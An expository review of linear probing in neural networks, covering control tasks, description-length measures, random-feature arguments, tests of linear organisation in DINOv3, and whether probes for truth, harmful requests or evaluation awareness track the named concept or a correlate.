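H(T) is the uncertainty about the tag before seeing the representation R, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Nobody can compute H(T | R) directly, but it is at most the probe's cross-entropy, the average of −log₂ of the probability that the probe assigns to the correct tag. For English parts of speech, H(T) was 3.61 bits, and the best probe tested on BERT, a language model from Google, had a cross-entropy of 0.23 bits. Subtracting gives an estimate of 3.38 bits for the information R carries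 about the tag. A weaker probe with a cross-entropy of 0.5 would give 3.11 bits for the same vectors, so deliberately choosing a weak probe makes the estimate worse. On this view, it is pointless to ask whether the representation encodes the tag or the probe learned the task, because learning the task from R is how one finds out what R contains.

They also see no reason for control tasks to penalise memorising words, since that is part of knowing a language. Control tasks are also unlike ordinary language because each word always gets the same label, as if "love" were always a noun or always a verb. A lookup table with no trained weights can therefore solve a control task as well as any other method.

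Their own baseline keeps the same labels but changes the representation. They replace each contextual vector with a fixed vector for the word type and measure how many bits the context adds. With fixed vectors from fastText, an older method, context added 0.16 bits for parts of speech in English. BERT did better than fastText in only five of 11 languages, which suggests that the word itself carries most of the information needed to tag it correctly.

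Activations can't hold more information about the tags than the sentence they come from. If different sentences always give different activations, the activations can't hold less either, because one could in principle recover the sentence from them. A perfect probe would therefore measure the same amount of information in BERT, in a network with random weights that keeps sentences distinct, and in the raw text. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that perfect probes would teach us about language and nothing about the representation, which they acknowledge is uncomfortable.

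This seems to me less a refutation of simple probes than a demonstration that mutual information is the wrong quantity for the purpose.

As in Alain and Bengio's lion example, information matters only if it is in a usable form, and the next layer of a network can't run an arbitrary decoder on h. Pimentel and colleagues grant most of this. They accept that BERT may make syntax easier to extract and urge others to define ease of extraction properly.

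In their results, BERT appeared to carry less information than the fixed word vectors in several languages, by 0.13 bits in Turkish, for example. This can't happen in theory, because BERT's contextual vector also identifies the word. The probes had too little data to extract all the information in BERT's vectors.

The two sides' controls are more alike than the dispute suggests. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) argues, with a derivation and experiments, that randomising the labels and randomising the representations are equivalent ways to control a probe.

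### Measuring effort

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, offer one way to define how easily labels can be predicted from activation vectors. Suppose Alice and Bob both have the vectors, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. The easier the labels are to predict from the vectors, the shorter her message can be. The length of this message, called the description length, depends on both the probe's errors and the effort needed to arrive at the probe.

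The online code is one way to count the bits. Alice sends the first block of labels without using a probe, at log₂K bits each for K possible labels. She and the receiver then train the same probe on that block, and Alice uses its predictions to compress the next block. A label to which the probe gives probability p takes −log₂p bits. After each block, they retrain the probe on everything sent so far, until all the labels are sent.

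Suppose eight yes/no labels are encoded in blocks of two, two and four. The first block takes 2 bits. If one probe learns the pattern from that block and gives each later label a probability of 0.9, the other six labels take about 0.15 bits each, for a total of 2.9 bits. If another probe also needs the second block to learn the pattern, that block takes another 2 bits and the total is 4.6. Both probes end up equally accurate, but the second needed more data.

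The other method, the variational code, directly counts the bits needed to send the probe's weights. Its length is the expected number of bits needed to send the labels, plus a penalty for how far the probe's weights move from an agreed starting distribution. Weights that need little precision take few bits to send.

Voita and Titov repeated the part-of-speech experiment on ELMo with a probe that had two hidden layers. On the word vectors beneath ELMo's two contextual layers, accuracy was higher for random tags (96.3%) than for real ones (93.7%), but the online code was shorter for real tags (173,000 bits) than for random ones (302,000). On the first contextual layer, the code took 96,000 bits for real tags and 515,000 for random ones. The variational code also prunes the probe as it trains. Each hidden layer started with 1,000 units, and pruning left 55 and 35 for real tags and 272 and 260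 for random ones. Across ten probe designs on the word vectors, accuracy was higher for random tags in eight, while description length was shorter for real tags in all ten.

This answers the complaint that selectivity requires someone to tune the probe, but it doesn't settle which layer is better. Real tags took 96,000 bits on ELMo's first layer and 115,000 on its second, so the first layer is better by description length and accuracy, but not by selectivity. The measures disagree because anything in a layer that makes tagging easier, including word identity, lowers Voita and Titov's figure for real tags, while selectivity subtracts some of that help.

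Description length depends on the family of probes, and it has no natural threshold above which a property counts as hard to read. The variational and online codes can also disagree. On the task of deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing, the variational code was slightly shorter for a randomised ELMo than for the trained model's second layer (54,300 bits against 56,800), but the online code was shorter for the trained model (55,000 bits against 65,000). The online figure is probably the better guide. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cites earlier work in which variational codes gave loose estimates and online codes gave much tighter ones.

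### Controls in current studies

Many recent studies use a weaker control than Hewitt and Liang's, often while citing them. These studies shuffle the labels among individual examples, so a word or question no longer has a consistent label for the probe to memorise. Barez and colleagues also define a control task loosely, as random labels for inputs, and say that high selectivity indicates that the representation "genuinely encodes the target property".

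With shuffled labels and a proper held-out set, a probe of any capacity can beat chance only by luck. In a typical result from *Knowing Before Answering* (2026), probes for a three-way label scored between 69% and 91% across 13 language models, and fell to 33% on average after shuffling. The drop shows that the real labels have some relation to the activations, and the shuffling test would also expose a leak between training and test data. The test can't show how much the probe could have memorised, because nothing it memorises from shuffled labels would help it on held-out data.

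In *Cosine Misleads*, Zhang, Fang and Liang (2026) probed a model that answers multiple-choice questions about images, using 191 questions and vectors of 2,048 numbers. For the control, they assigned each question a letter from A to D uniformly at random, so control accuracy should be near 25%. But the real answers included 71 As and only 23 Ds. A probe that ignored the activations and always answered A would score 37% on the real labels and appear to have a selectivity of about 12 points. Their best probe reached 69.1%, far above that baseline. Probes at another position scored between 32.5% and 41.9%, so the imbalance could account for most or all of their apparent selectivity. Hewitt and Liang avoided this problem by drawing control tags from the real distribution.

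Shuffling is more valuable as a measure of luck, particularly in small datasets. *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (2026) describes a probe that used brain recordings to distinguish two forms of dementia, with a score of 0.670. Shuffled labels averaged 0.517, but about one shuffle in ten did as well as the real labels. Choosing the best of many layers increases the role of luck. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026), probes for whether a medical answer was correct scored 0.71 to 0.77, where 0.5 is chance. Shuffled labels averaged 0.488 over all layers but reached 0.622 at the best layer of one model. The paper concludes that the probe detects correctness and not spurious structure, but shuffling can't establish this because it also destroys any link between the labels and spurious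 structure.

A better control keeps the regularity the probe may be exploiting and breaks only its link to the concept. *Refit the Probe* (2026) does this for networks that track a changing state through a sequence of symbols. Some states are more likely at certain positions, so a probe could gain accuracy from position alone. The control moves each sequence's full series of labels to a different sequence, which preserves the link between labels and position. Control accuracy stayed at the level predicted by position alone, which was 24% in a task about nested brackets, while the real probes reached 100%.

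Researchers can also change the probe's input. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) replaces the activations with counts of short strings of letters from the text, to find out how much a probe can predict from the wording alone. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) lists a similar control that uses the prompt's tokens, as well as controls that use random numbers or activations from the untrained network.

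Comparison with an untrained network often weakens a probing result the most, because random layers preserve much of their input. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) looked for a signature in the activations that marks passages a model has memorised. The average effect was 0.323 in the trained model and 0.188 in an untrained model, which has memorised nothing, so nearly three fifths of the effect needed no training. In the untrained model, the effect was strongest at the first layer and had vanished by the sixth, where the trained model still showed 0.241.

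Some directions leave little room for memorising. A researcher can average the activations for examples with a property, subtract the average for examples without it, and apply the direction to a separate dataset. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) points out that the probe's capacity is then no longer the main worry. The study compares such directions with random directions and shuffled labels.

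### What high selectivity supports

High selectivity on a control task like Hewitt and Liang's supports availability in a stronger sense than accuracy does. It means that the activations group different words with the same tag so that one set of weights can pick them out, and the probe doesn't have to memorize each word's tag. This grouping needn't depend on context, since fixed word vectors that separated nouns from verbs would also give a selective probe.

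High selectivity also doesn't show that a probe reads the property it is meant to detect. German nouns are capitalised, so a probe that read only capitalisation would find them very accurately. It would also be highly selective, because random tags don't follow capitalisation. Selectivity penalises rules that have to be stored word by word, but it can still be high when a probe uses a simple rule about the wrong property.

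Selectivity also does not show how the information is organised or whether the model uses it. Every ELMo result in these experiments came from frozen vectors, so a first-layer probe would have the same selectivity even if the second layer ignored parts of speech.

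## Can a concept be read from features that are not organised around it?

Suppose a and b are each either −1 or 1, and we want to know whether they match. No linear readout of (a, b) can determine this. The scores w₁a + w₂b + c for the two matching pairs, (1, 1) and (−1, −1), add up to 2c, and so do the scores for the two mismatched pairs. If both matches had positive scores and both mismatches had negative ones, 2c would have to be both positive and negative.

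Suppose a and b are fed into two fixed units, relu(a + b) and relu(−a − b), where relu(x) equals x when x is positive and 0 otherwise. For (1, 1) the units output 2 and 0, for (−1, −1) they output 0 and 2, and for a mismatched pair they both output 0. The outputs sum to 2 for a match and 0 for a mismatch, so a readout with weights (1, 1) and bias −1 classifies every pair correctly.

Nobody trained these units to detect matches. A linear readout can still do so because, on these four inputs, the first unit equals ½(1 + a + b + ab) and the second equals ½(1 − a − b + ab). Adding them cancels a and b and leaves 1 + ab, where ab is 1 for a match and −1 for a mismatch. Any other unit of the form relu(u₁a + u₂b) would also have supplied a nonzero multiple of ab, unless u₁ or u₂ were zero.

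Something similar may happen in language models. *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, reports that probes can often read whether exactly one of two unrelated features is present, even when the model has no obvious use for that information. One commenter suggested that the model computes each feature slightly differently when the other is present, and that a probe can detect this small but systematic difference. Another commenter tried a similar experiment and got over 90% accuracy on the individual features, but at most 75% on whether exactly one was present. This is weak support for the post's finding, because a readout of the two individual features alone can already classify three of the four possible cases correctly.

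### Random features

*Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) uses a classical result about random features to show how generally a concept can be read from features that are not organised around it. Suppose each unit computes a random function of the input, drawn independently from some large family, and the concept equals a weighted average over the whole family. If each of the d units is given its weight from that average, divided by d, the weighted sum of the units approximates the concept, much as a poll of d people approximates the opinion of a country. The expected squared error is at most K²R²/d, where K is the largest output a unit can have and R measures how large the weights must be.

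With enough random units, a linear readout can recover any concept the family can express. Whether this is practical depends on R, which may be modest for a smooth property such as an object's position but enormous for whether a paragraph is ironic. The result also guarantees only that good weights exist, and a probe must still learn them from a limited number of labelled examples.

This problem is separate from the one that selectivity addresses. A probe on random features may have learned a regularity that holds on new inputs, without memorising anything, and still provide no evidence about what training did to the network.

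### Linear world models

Kutluozen and colleagues contrast random features with what they call a linear world model, which is a strict form of organisation. Let z be a list of concept values, such as the coordinates of the objects in a picture, rescaled so that its entries are uncorrelated and each has variance 1. The activation vector is

h = Wz + μ + ε,

where W is a matrix, μ is a constant vector and ε is whatever remains, uncorrelated with z. The network is a linear world model of z if the variance of ε is small compared with the variance of Wz. Apart from a small remainder, the activations are then a stretched and rotated copy of the concepts. ("World model" has broader meanings elsewhere.)

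Kutluozen and colleagues propose three tests of this condition, and the two units from the matching example show how each works.

Reverse predictivity turns the probe around and predicts the activations from the concept:

reverse R² = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖².

Here ĥ is the best linear prediction of h from z, h̄ is the average activation vector, and E is the average over inputs. If the four pairs are equally common, each unit has variance 3/4, and whether a and b match accounts for a third of it. Reverse R² is therefore 1/3, although the ordinary, forward R² is 1.

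A low value can be misleading if no concept could have scored much higher. A prediction made from r independent numbers can vary along only r directions, so it can't capture more variance than the r directions along which h varies most, its leading principal components. This gives a ceiling,

C = (λ₁ + … + λᵣ) / (λ₁ + … + λ_d),

where λ₁ to λ_d are the variances along all d components, largest first. In the example, the leading component is the difference between the two units, which equals a + b and carries 2/3 of the variance. The ceiling is 2/3, and matching reaches half of it.

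Spectral concentration measures whether the leading components are linear functions of the concept. It is the average share of variance that z predicts in the first r components, after each is rescaled to variance 1. The example scores 0 because the units' main direction of variation, a + b, is uncorrelated with whether a and b match, even though a probe can read matching perfectly from the same units.

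The remaining test is transfer, in which a probe trained in one condition has to work in another. Suppose a probe for matching is trained only on examples with a = 1. The second unit is then always 0, so a standard probe puts all its weight on the first. When a = −1, the first unit is always 0, so the probe gives every input the same answer and is right half the time.

Low scores on these tests rule out a linear world model of the chosen concepts, but high scores don't establish one.

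### The same accuracy with different organisation

Kutluozen and colleagues first tried the tests in a simulation in which each input depended on two hidden coordinates. A fixed layer of 256 random cosine functions turned the coordinates into the input, and a small ReLU network turned the input into features. One version of the network kept its random starting weights. Two others were trained to predict the coordinates through a linear readout, one of them with weight decay, a penalty on large weights.

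Once the networks were about 100 units wide, a probe could read the coordinates just as well from the untrained network as from the trained ones. At a width of 1,024, forward R² was 1.000 for all three networks.

| Network | Reverse R² | Ceiling | Spectral concentration | Transfer R² |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trained with weight decay | 0.996 | 0.996 | 1.00 | 1.000 |
| Trained without it | 0.786 | 0.797 | about 1 | 0.996 |
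| Untrained | about 0.2 | about 0.25 | 0.71 | 0.892 |

(For transfer, the probe trained on points near the centre of the coordinate square and had to predict those further out.)

Weight decay probably matters because a readout needs large weights to amplify a direction along which h barely varies. Penalising those weights pushes the coordinates into the directions of greatest variance. The two trained networks had the same task and the same forward R², but differed in how much of their variation was unrelated to the coordinates.

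Even the untrained network reached about four fifths of the attainable share. Everything in this simulation depends on the two coordinates, so even random features vary mostly with them. A result given as a share of this ceiling is therefore hard to interpret without the result from an untrained network on the same data.

### Where a trained image network falls

The main experiment used DINOv3, an image network that Meta trained without labels. Kutluozen and colleagues drew 20,000 scenes, each containing four people and two animals, half in an underwater style and half in a western one. They then tried to recover the 12 position coordinates from the 768-number vector DINOv3 produces to summarise each image.

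Forward R² averaged 0.88, and researchers often cite results like this as evidence that a network represents position. An untrained copy reached only 0.33, but much of that gap came from the probe's settings. The untrained features vary less, so a fixed penalty on the probe's weights lowered their score more. With a tuned penalty, the trained network scored 0.91 and the untrained copy 0.66.

Reverse R² was 0.18 for the trained network and 0.02 for the untrained one. In the underwater scenes, the trained network reached 0.35 of its ceiling and the untrained one 0.05. Spectral concentration, averaged over both styles, was 0.26 for the trained network and 0.03 for the untrained one. Position is much more prominent in DINOv3 than in a random network, but it doesn't explain most of the variation in DINOv3's activations. Kutluozen and colleagues place the network between the two extremes and don't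 expect general-purpose networks to become linear world models, because their training doesn't favour the particular concepts a researcher picks.

From the smallest version of DINOv3 tested to the largest, position became easier to read from the features (forward R² rose from 0.86 to 0.91) but explained less of their variance (reverse R² fell from 0.26 to 0.17). Ranking these networks by probe accuracy would therefore give the opposite order to ranking them by how strongly their features are organised around position.

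A comparison with raw pixels makes it less clear what training added. Kutluozen and colleagues also ran the tests on the images themselves, shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels. Averaged over the two styles, the pixels had a forward R² of 0.995 and reached 0.42 of their ceiling in the reverse test. DINOv3's summary vector reached 0.31, and the average of its vectors for individual image patches reached 0.47. By this measure, the scenes were already organised by position before any network processed them. The trained network clearly scores higher than one with random weights, but the reverse scores don't establish that DINOv3 created this organisation.

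Transfer is more informative, because a readout tied to particular pixels should do worse when the drawing style changes. With the patch averages, the correlation between predicted and true positions fell from 0.91 within a style to 0.65 across styles, and from 0.51 to 0.23 for the untrained network. Kutluozen and colleagues emphasise that the gap between the networks remained across styles, but the absolute figures are less impressive. With the summary vector, transfer R² was only 0.16 in one direction and 0.31 in the other, even after they rescaled the probe's output to suit the new style, so much of what made position readable at 0.88 was specific to the style.

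### What these tests can miss

All three tests are linear, so they can give a low score to a concept that a network encodes faithfully along a curve. Reverse predictivity and spectral concentration also depend on variance, so they give too low a score to a concept that is rarely active or lies along a direction of small variance, even if the rest of the network depends on it heavily. A low reverse R² is evidence about how the features are organised, but it doesn't establish whether the network uses the concept.

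An untrained network can score high when the images are simple. On dSprites, a collection of single white shapes on a black background, the trained DINOv3 had a higher forward R² than untrained copies (0.42 against 0.16) but a lower reverse R² (0.09 against 0.61). In such images, a few factors such as position and size account for much of the variation in the pixels, and a random network that stays close to its input inherits this structure. Scores also depend on how the concepts are encoded. On a set of simple 3D scenes, DINOv3's reverse R² was 0.56 below that of its untrained copies when the researchers encoded cyclic factors as points on a circle, and 0.08 above it when every factor was a plain number.

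Kutluozen and colleagues tested only vision models. They say the tests apply unchanged to language models once someone specifies the concepts, but specifying them is hard for text. A drawing program has a complete list of the numbers that define each scene, while nobody has such a list for a paragraph.

Comparisons with untrained language models are a partial substitute. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia-160m, a small language model, at the places' names. The researchers then kept the model's trained word embeddings but gave the later layers random weights. A probe still reached an R² of about 0.38 at the last layer. Some of the geographic information in the model's activations was therefore already in the word embeddings, and random layers passed it along.

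Random layers do less well without a fitted weighted sum. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) searched for features detectable from a model's raw activations without training a probe. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, the features averaged between 0.76 and 0.84 in three trained models and between 0.60 and 0.68 in untrained copies. In two of the untrained copies, none of the 175 candidates reached the threshold of 0.75, and in the third, 11 did. Fitting weights across many random units can recover a concept that no small group of units carries clearly, which is one reason a feature that needs no fitting is more impressive.

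### Linear but unreadable

Conversely, a network can store a concept linearly even though a linear probe can't read it. Suppose a layer has two numbers and stores three concepts: cat along (2, 2), happy along (3, 0) and question along (0, 3). At most two concepts are present at once, and the activation vector is the sum of their directions.

| Concepts present | Activation vector | Score with weights (1, 1) and bias −3.5 |
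| --- | --- | --- |
| None | (0, 0) | −3.5 |
| Happy | (3, 0) | −0.5 |
| Question | (0, 3) | −0.5 |
| Cat | (2, 2) | 0.5 |
| Cat and happy | (5, 2) | 3.5 |
| Cat and question | (2, 5) | 3.5 |
| Happy and question | (3, 3) | 2.5 |

If the training texts never include a happy question without a cat, this readout detects cats perfectly in training but wrongly reports a cat in any such text afterwards. Refitting the linear readout can't fix this, because the vector for a cat alone lies on the straight line between (0, 0) and (3, 3), so its score must lie between theirs. If the readout correctly scores both of those below its threshold for reporting a cat, it will score the cat below the threshold too. A lookup table could still identify every combination, because all seven vectors are different.

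Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, argue that researchers routinely confuse combining concepts linearly with being able to read them linearly. Their example has a million concepts, with 100 active at a time. Ignoring constant factors, a nonlinear decoder needs about 920 dimensions and a linear one about 20,000, while a typical language model has 4,096.

These figures depend on the requirement to read every concept in every allowed combination. The formula for interference shows why a single probe may escape it. If a_j is the direction of concept j and z_j its strength, a readout with weights w gives

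w·h = Σ z_j (w·a_j),

so concept j disturbs the reading only if it is present and w·a_j is not zero. A common concept whose direction stays clear of its usual companions can be easy to read in a crowded layer, while many rarer concepts are not.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested the effect on artificial data with known concepts. The target concept appeared with only one half of the other concepts during training, and with only the other half in the test. With up to 500 concepts, a linear probe was right about 83% of the time on the new combinations, and sparse coding was right 92% of the time. Sparse coding has the same kind of objective as a sparse autoencoder, but it runs a new search for the active concepts behind each activation vector instead of using a trained encoder. When the researchers supplied the true concept directions instead of estimating them, accuracy was about 97% even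 with 10,000 concepts. So the activations contained information about the target concept that the linear probe could not fully extract.

Sparse autoencoders did no better than probes on raw activations. In their published abstract, Barin-Pacela and colleagues attribute this to the fixed encoder, which has to produce its list in one pass. In an updated version of the paper, they attribute it to the learned directions instead and report that replacing the encoder doesn't help. Garg and colleagues proved that passing a linear readout through a bias and a ReLU, which is how the standard encoder computes each entry in its list, doesn't substantially reduce the number of dimensions the readout needs.

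Linear probes have done much better in tests on real language models. On eight text-classification tasks with Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google, they averaged 95.6% accuracy, and sparse coding averaged 95.8%. But none of these tasks withheld combinations of concepts, and Barin-Pacela and colleagues know of no public benchmark for natural language that does. So far, the failure on new combinations has been proven possible and observed in simulations, but how often it affects probes on deployed models is unknown.

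### Must transformers make information linear?

One defence of probes holds that linear readability is common in language models because the architecture requires it. Elhage and colleagues argue briefly in the toy-models paper that a unit in the next layer can select a linearly represented feature in a single step, because the unit begins by computing a weighted sum. Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, turn this argument into a theorem about transformers and conclude that these models are "interpretable by design".

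The argument starts from two places where a transformer reads the residual stream linearly. Attention applies fixed matrices to the vectors it copies between positions, and the last step computes each token's score as a weighted sum. When such a step reads a feature from an activation vector h with weights w, it computes w·h. If two contexts give the same value of w·h, their activation vectors can differ only in directions perpendicular to w. The step's reading of the feature therefore depends only on the component of h along w, whatever the context.

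The theorem is correct, but it assumes most of what a defender of probes would want to prove. Saurez and colleagues define a "communicable" feature as one that a linear step can decode, and the theorem applies only to communicable features. It shows only that if a linear readout works in every context, there is a fixed direction along which it works. The two ReLU units satisfy it with w = (1, 1), even though matching accounts for only a third of their variance, so the theorem cannot establish whether a concept organises the representation.

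The architecture also doesn't force a network to make information linear before using it. If a layer holds only a and b, no linear readout there can detect a match, but the next feed-forward step can compute relu(a + b) and relu(−a − b), and every later layer can use the result. Attention can also use information nonlinearly, because the weight that one position gives another depends on a product of their two vectors. Saurez and colleagues acknowledge that features which work through attention in this way may not fit their account.

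The argument is strongest at the very end of the network. But Lee and colleagues noted that the clearest readouts tend to come from the middle layers, after which several nonlinear steps can still rearrange the information.

Saurez and colleagues also ran an experiment that supports a more modest claim, that training doesn't always make a model's answers linearly readable when the output step doesn't require it. They trained a small transformer to divide numbers modulo 97, replacing its usual linear output step with a nonlinear one. The model reached about 95% accuracy on held-out problems, while a linear probe on the same activations reached about 20%. With some random starting points, the model arranged the numbers in a circle, and in those runs the probe succeeded too. If a model with a linear output step had reached 95%, its answers would have been linearly readable by definition, because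 that step is itself a linear readout.

Their most useful evidence for probes doesn't depend on the theorem. They took a model's vector for a class name, such as "Apple", subtracted the average over all the class names, and used the result as a readout for descriptions such as "The fruit associated with Newton's discovery of gravity". They fitted no weights to labelled examples. In LLaMA3-8B, the best attention head for each task identified the right animal group out of six, such as mammals or birds, 84% of the time and the right emotion out of six 52% of the time. Picking the best of many heads inflates these figures somewhat, but chance would give 17% in both tasks. A probe with fitted weights can assemble a concept from random features, but here the class names fixed the readout's direction in advance, so its success is harder to attribute to fitting.

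## Is the readout tracking the named concept or a correlate?

Researchers usually fit a readout to labels, and yes-or-no labels don't specify which concept they mark. Any property that varies with the labels is an equally good target for the fit, even if it isn't the one the researcher had in mind.

Suppose a layer holds two numbers. The first is 1 if a statement is true and −1 if it is false. The second is −3 if the statement contains the word "not" and 3 if it doesn't. The training data include only statements like the first two in this table, and b is 0 throughout.

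| Statement | Activation vector | Score with weights (1, 0) | Score with weights (0, ⅓) | Score with weights (0.1, 0.3) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Paris is in France. | (1, 3) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Paris is not in France. | (−1, −3) | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Paris is in Japan. | (−1, 3) | −1 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Paris is not in Japan. | (1, −3) | 1 | −1 | −0.8 |

The first readout tracks truth, the second tracks the format of the sentence, and the third mixes them. All three give the same output on the training data and on any held-out statement of the same two kinds, as would any weights with w₁ + 3w₂ = 1. A fitting method that penalises large weights will produce (0.1, 0.3), because format varies more than truth here and so needs less weight to have the same effect. That readout gets both new statements wrong.

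Adding statements like the last two to the training data makes (1, 0) the only exact fit, but that is because this layer holds nothing else. In a real network, other properties, such as whether an atlas supports the statement, would still coincide with truth in all four rows.

### When each label has its own source

Researchers can easily create such a coincidence by collecting each class of examples from a different source. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) gave 250 questions from each of three benchmarks to the language model Qwen3-14B. They labelled one benchmark deductive (applying rules), one inductive (generalising from cases) and one abductive (finding the best explanation). At layer 32 of 40, a linear probe identified the type of reasoning with 100% accuracy. A probe trained to identify the benchmark would have had the same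 labels, so this result can't show which of the two the probe detected. The probe could have used many differences in format. For instance, the abductive questions had two answer options and the others had four.

Sahoo and colleagues then removed from the activations everything that a regression could predict from the benchmark, the number of options and the length of the response. Accuracy fell to about 33.5%, where chance is 33.3%, and they conclude that the separation came entirely from format. That doesn't follow, because benchmark and reasoning type coincide perfectly here, so removing whatever the benchmark predicts would also remove any representation of reasoning type. They concede that the method may discard genuine signal, and they leave a milder version, which omits the benchmark from the regression, to future work. The experiment does establish that the original 100% accuracy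 was no evidence about reasoning. Testing whether the model represents reasoning type would require questions of all three types in one format.

A more informative test leaves a whole source out of training. Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026), in *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora*, did this with 6,049 essays by language learners, from nine collections in seven languages. They trained linear and nonlinear probes on seven models to predict each writer's proficiency level. The probes' agreement with the official levels, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, averaged 0.587 on new essays from the same collections and 0.379 on collections left out of training. A baseline using only essay, sentence and word length fell from 0.446 to 0.336, so the probes' advantage over it shrank from 0.141 to 0.043.

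A probe could improve its predictions considerably by recognising which collection an essay came from. Only two of the 806 Italian essays were above the lower intermediate level, B1, while only one of the 488 essays in one of the English collections was below it. But part of the fall in agreement comes from differences in how the collections assigned levels. One used the course a student attended, and another used comparisons by crowdsourced judges. Even a perfect readout of proficiency would lose some agreement when moving between such standards.

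A readout can also track the wording of prompts instead of the concept it is named for. Several groups have looked for evaluation awareness, an internal sign that a model registers that it is being tested. They take the difference in average activations between prompts that announce a test and prompts that suggest ordinary use, then measure how well that direction separates other examples. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël combined six ways of announcing a test with six ways of suggesting ordinary use, and wrapped each of the 36 pairs around identical tasks. Directions from the same pair but different tasks had a cosine of 0.9995, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Directions from different pairs had an average cosine of 0.37.

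Each wording therefore gave a different stable direction. The choice of wording determined whether larger models seemed more or less aware of being tested. Across four models of different sizes, the correlation between score and size ranged from −0.99 to 0.94 depending on the wording. Two published studies disagree about the sign of this correlation, and both of their results fall within that range. Four models is a small sample, but both signs also appeared in two other model families.

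The examples used for scoring had a flaw of their own. Those labelled as tests were synthetic multiple-choice questions, and the rest were real requests from users. A classifier that only counted words could separate them with an AUC of 0.993. (AUC is the probability that a random positive example scores above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect and 0 is perfectly inverted.)

### A stable readout of the wrong thing

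It may seem reassuring when a readout still works after the model changes. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) trained probes for harmful requests on four models and applied them unchanged to eight models that developers had made from those four by further training. The probes' training set, XSTest, deliberately puts alarming words in both safe and harmful prompts, as in "How can I kill a Python process?" and "How can I kill a person?" Further training had rotated the direction from safe to unsafe prompts by 17 to 35 degrees, but the probes' AUC on XSTest changed by at most 0.027. Their AUC on the original models was between 0.88 and 0.93, well above the 0.73 of the best classifier that saw only the text.

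Tsatsos then tried the original probes on prompts from other benchmarks. They flagged 59 to 81% of the toxic prompts and at most 3% of ordinary instructions, but they also flagged 29 to 42% of benign prompts that sound harmful. The probes therefore respond partly to the appearance of harm, though some of these errors may be disputable because the labels come from the benchmark's own moderation. The probes' survival after retraining couldn't have revealed this, because retraining changes how a network encodes prompts but not which prompts merely sound dangerous. A readout of apparent harm can survive retraining just as well as a readout of harm.

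### Is there a truth direction?

Researchers have tested truth more thoroughly in this way than any other concept, partly because a reliable readout of it might reveal when a model is lying. Marks and Tegmark (2023) made the main case for a general truth direction in *The Geometry of Truth*. They plotted activations for simple true and false statements, trained probes and intervened on the activations. They concluded that sufficiently large models represent the truth of such statements linearly. The directions they found transferred across topics and sentence structures.

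Wording doesn't explain most of Marks and Tegmark's results. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) reports that classifiers given only the words of the statements score close to chance on most of the datasets. Comparing a probe with such a classifier can also change how a transfer result looks. A wording-based classifier trained on statements that one number is larger than another gets every "smaller than" statement wrong, presumably because the pairs of numbers that make the first kind true make the second kind false. On the same test, Marks and Tegmark's probes got 7% right on a model with 13 billion parameters and 55% on one with 70 billion. The smaller model's probe behaves almost exactly like the wording-based classifier, while the larger model's probe at least partly departs from it. A comparison with 50% alone would hide this difference, because both probes would look like failures.

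*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) also offers a plausible account of why training might produce a truth direction. A one-layer transformer learned from artificial text in which true statements tended to appear with other true ones, and false with false, so telling the two apart helped it predict what came next. It first memorised individual facts and only much later separated true from false along a line. This makes a truth direction more credible, but the same pressure would produce a direction for anything else that clusters in documents, such as the style of a reliable source.

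Burns, Ye and colleagues tried to find truth without labels in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). Their method, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), shows the model a statement and its negation, to which a probe gives probabilities p⁺ and p⁻. It then chooses the weights that minimise the average of

(1 − p⁺ − p⁻)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second stops the probe from answering 0.5 to everything. A pair scored 0.9 and 0.1 has a loss of 0.01, while a pair scored 0.5 and 0.5 has a loss of 0.25. Truth fits this pattern, but *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) points out that any yes/no property should be equally consistent. Whether most people would agree with a statement is one such property. Training without labels avoids labeling mistakes, but it doesn't determine which of these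 properties the probe tracks.

### Levinstein and Herrmann's objections

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, tested CCS and a probe that Azaria and Mitchell had trained on labelled statements. They used LLaMA 30B, according to a shorter version of the paper, *Still no lie detector for LLMs*. Both methods failed to generalise in very basic ways. For instance, the supervised probe had been trained on statements without negations and failed on negated versions of them.

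They also argue that such methods are unlikely to succeed even if language models have beliefs. A follow-up, *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024), argues that this is because researchers need settled, unambiguous facts as examples, and for such facts many other properties coincide with truth, such as being accepted by the scientific community, or being true and easy to verify online. Negations are easy to add to a dataset, but true statements that scientists reject are much harder to write and label with confidence.

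This second objection seems stronger to me because more data of the usual kind wouldn't resolve it. How much it matters depends on what the readout is used for. A readout of scientific consensus would work well for checking facts, but poorly for finding out what a model computes internally about a disputed question.

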